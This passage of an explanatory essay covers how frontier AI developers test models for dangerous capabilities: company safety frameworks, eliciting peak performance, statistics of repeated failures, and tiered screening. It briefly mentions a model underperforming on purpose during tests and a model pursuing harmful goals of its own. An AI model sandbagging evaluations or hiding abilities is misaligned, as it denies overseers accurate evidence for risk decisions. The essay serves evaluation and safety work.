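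Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to the combined rule. Google runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

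Google examines versions of the model at the end of a post-training run to detect such a change. It considers their general benchmark scores, size, provenance and modality (the kinds of input and output they handle). It measures the change from the last version that had a full assessment, so that many small updates don't add up to a large change unnoticed. It may then run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds serve the same purpose as the growth allowance in a margin.

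OpenAI's rules are changing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on the three tracked categories, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of the company's approach. The company was then also publishing the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California law and the European Union's Code of Practice. This second document sets out risk tiers for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for hacking.

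OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal from September, goes further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever subject the run covers. The proposal is a set of early guidelines, though, and the value of the documentation would depend on the quality of the tests behind it.

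The European Code of Practice requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment. Once an update has used up that allowance, the old assessment no longer supports the decision to accept the risk.

Neither Anthropic's trigger nor Google's exempts a domain because the training data left it out, and OpenAI defines its categories by type of harm, not by subject of training. But these rules leave room for judgement, and a team could still rely on the missing data when making that judgement. Google's rule depends partly on what the company believes an update could do. A team convinced that mathematics training can't affect biology could sincerely conclude that its claim about biology still held and skip the assessment. OpenAI did something similar with o3 Operator when it carried over the hacking and self-improvement ratings without reporting new tests. To close this gap,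 a framework could require the team to support its belief with new scores from the domain, even if they come only from a short automated test.

### Getting the model's best performance

A new test is of little use unless it measures the best the model can do. Testers need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal can look like ignorance. They should give the model the tools an attacker could have, several attempts at each task, and a token budget large enough that adding more no longer helps. They should also fine-tune it on the task, because a user with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could do the same.

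Barnett and Thiergart give an example of why a model needs retesting when its scaffolding improves. On CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Project Naptime then ran the same model with better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. At the invented suite's slope of 0.15, going from 5% to 71% requires a gain of almost 26 index points, but the invented developer had allowed only 3 for elicitation.

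Experienced testers also make such mistakes. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low and began tracking the gaps. Yet in 2026 it admitted that oversights it found late in testing had put it at risk of underestimating Mythos Preview's capabilities.

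An outsider can't spot these errors from the score alone, so the safety case should describe the tools, budget and number of attempts, and show how the score changed as the testers tried harder. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they hadn't found the model's limit. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends varying the wording of questions, prompting all the models in a comparison the same way, and checking whether low scores come from refusals. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is another reason to fine-tune it on the task.

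Computing is often the smaller part of the cost of retesting. Even 68 runs of the Zero Energy network, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, would come to about $11,000. Skilled people's time is harder to find. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late and used the extra time to refine its elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Fine-tuning also requires training examples, and in biology an expert has to write or check them.

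When time is short, a team may be tempted to test only the domains it has just trained the model on. This relies on the data-absence argument, because it assumes the model can't improve in a domain without new training data from it. If training on mathematics and code has improved the model's biology, only a new biology test can reveal it. Without one, the old score stays in the safety case, where readers may mistake it for a current one.

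Skipping a domain also harms later assessments, because each model tested on the proxy tasks adds a point to the curve behind the capability bound. If developers stop testing a domain, its curve soon has no recent points. Testing some domains with less effort is nearly as bad. If the team builds special tools for the programming tests but uses one plain prompt for the biology tests, the model may look weak in biology only because the team put less effort into testing it.

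### What a run of failures proves

Even with excellent elicitation, a model that fails ten times might succeed on the eleventh try. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each run. The chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that the failures leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

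| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large n, this is close to 3 ÷ n. Ten failures don't rule out a capability, because a model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

The developer in the invented example now finishes its retest by running the proxy tasks 30 times on the updated model, which fails every time. This puts the success rate below 9.5%, just under the 10% level of concern. The developer no longer has to allow for variation between models, because it has tested this model directly.

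However, the result covers only the model as it performed that day. The 6-point margin for elicitation and growth still applies, so the developer has to show that the success rate would stay below 10% even if the model were 6 points more capable. At a slope of 0.15, a gain of 6 points multiplies the odds of success by e^0.9, or about 2.46. A success rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and dividing those odds by 2.46 gives 1 to 22, or a success rate of 4.3%. The developer therefore has to show that the tested model's success rate is below 4.3%, which takes 68 failures in a row.

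A test that allows no successes can flag a model that is well below the level of concern. The index predicted a score of 2.7% for the updated model, and a model with that success rate has only a 44% chance of failing 30 runs in a row and a 16% chance of failing 68. A larger test that tolerates a few successes is fairer. If the developer allows up to two successes in 61 runs, the test still rules out a rate of 10% with 95% confidence, and the same model passes 77% of the time. The developer has to choose these numbers beforehand, because adding runs until the results look good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

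*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, works out this kind of test for any number of runs and successes. It also includes a sequential version, in which the tester weighs the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. When the model lacks the ability, this version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer runs on average.

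Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several abilities at once. Suppose a developer tests five domains at 95% confidence, and the model's true success rate is exactly at the level of concern in all of them. The developer would have a 23% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of error by five, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a 10% success rate from 29 to 44. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

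All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task usually aren't independent evidence about a whole domain, because they share the same prompt and tools. If the task depends on a trick the model doesn't know, or a tool is broken, every run fails for the same reason. Sixty-eight failures are then strong evidence that the model can't do that task in that setup, but say little about other tasks.

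Survey researchers have a rough correction for this problem, which arises when they interview several people from the same household:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation between runs of the same task)

Suppose the 68 runs were four attempts at each of 17 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. They would provide about as much information as 27 independent runs, and the highest plausible success rate would rise from 4.3% to just over 10%, so the developer couldn't rule out even the original level of concern. Using 68 different tasks would be better, though a fault in the shared setup could still spoil all the runs.

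The success rate is also for a single attempt. At 4.3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an almost 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A 10% level of concern may therefore be much too lenient for an attack that is easy to repeat and goes unnoticed when it fails.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Statistics can correct for too few runs but not for poor elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on CyberSecEval 2 with the original setup, and thousands more runs would only have measured that score more precisely. The same model could reach 71% with better scaffolding.

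Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do at a minimum but can't set an upper limit on its abilities. A model may fail because of the testers' methods, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best ones. A model that falls just short on every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from material in the prompt.

Forecasts based on regular testing can warn of dangerous abilities only if milder ones appear first, with enough time in between for someone to notice. One underlying improvement could produce both at once, so a developer could follow its testing schedule perfectly and still get no warning before the dangerous ability appeared.

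The best reply is a concession in the same paper that, to judge whether people could misuse a model, testers need to find only what people could get out of it, not everything it might be capable of. If testers are reliably better at this than attackers, their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. Testers at a large company can use a version without refusals, fine-tune it and spend heavily on computing, while the "technical non-expert" in the cyber safety case template has $1,000 and several weeks. This part of the safety case needs only the claim that this person couldn't use the model to cause the harm before the next test, which is much weaker than a claim about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

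Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important threats or abilities. The reply also depends on keeping the model's weights secret. Once someone steals or publishes them, attackers can do nearly everything the testers did, and a government with its own specialists might do more.

The reply doesn't work for a model that pursues harmful goals of its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out. Fine-tuning helps only partly because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, testers can't train a model on examples of attacks that nobody has invented. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check whether an attack worked, not examples, but a model that fails every attempt earns no rewards to learn from.

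Their argument is strong against an inability claim that depends on failed tests alone, but weaker when the model also has a low capability index. Companies work hard to get high scores on general benchmarks, so poor elicitation is less likely to explain a low index than a low score on a bioweapons test, where a high score is bad news for the company. When both are low, the developer has two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. They make inability probable for a limited time but don't prove it.

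### Cheap tests first

A developer could accept all this and still object that it can't run full tests in every domain after every update, because companies update their models often and trials with human participants can take months. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval gives this objection some support, since running full tests too often can make them worse.

The usual answer is tiered testing, in which cheap tests decide whether a model needs expensive ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment:

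- **Relative capability assessments** compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. Testers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the scores come close to the area of concern.
- **Bottleneck assessments** check for a specific skill that experts think stands in an attacker's way, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work.
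- **Threat simulations** have people carry out a harmless version of a large part of the attack, with and without the model, to see how much it helps.

For models behind the frontier, the comparison is usually enough. In the invented example, the developer could combine these assessments with its limit as follows:

| Stage | When to run it | What it includes | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | After every capability-raising update | The index and a short automated test in every domain | The index is below the limit and no domain score is unusually high |
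| Full proxy tests | When the screen raises a concern | Strong elicitation and enough varied tasks to rule out a 4.3% success rate | The model passes that standard |
| Threat simulation | When the proxy tests leave doubt | People attempting a realistic stand-in for the harm | The model gives them no meaningful help |

The screen has to cover the domains that the training data left out, or the developer will again be assuming that the model lacks a capability because its training data omitted it. The screen should also err on the side of false alarms, because an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed capability that leaves a false claim in the safety case.

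A developer can afford a sensitive screen, as an example with invented prices illustrates. Suppose a company makes 24 updates a year, screening each one costs $5,000 and a full round of tests costs $400,000. Full tests after every update would cost $9.6 million a year. If the screen sends one update in six on to full testing, the total falls to about $1.7 million. With a more sensitive screen that sends on one in three, the total is about $3.3 million. The saving depends mainly on how many updates go on to full testing, so a company whose models are already near the limit will save much less.

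OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example of acting on early results. The company issued its precautionary warning about Astra's hacking ability on August 7, after only a few days of internal evaluations. After further evaluations, it concluded on September 1 that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

A screen can still miss a dangerous change. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may score about the same as its predecessors on general tests but improve in a narrow area that matters for an attack. A new modality that could help with laboratory work, such as watching video of an experiment, may also deserve thorough testing even if the model's general scores are unremarkable, so an update that adds one should go straight to the full tests. The developer can estimate how often its screen misses dangerous changes by running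 the full tests on a few randomly chosen updates that passed the screen.

Tiered testing answers most of the objection about cost, but less of it in biology, where the expensive tests have few good substitutes. If a company gets a worrying screening result and can't afford those tests, it can't keep claiming that the model is incapable without running them, but it can still release the model with safeguards and argue that the safeguards control the risk.
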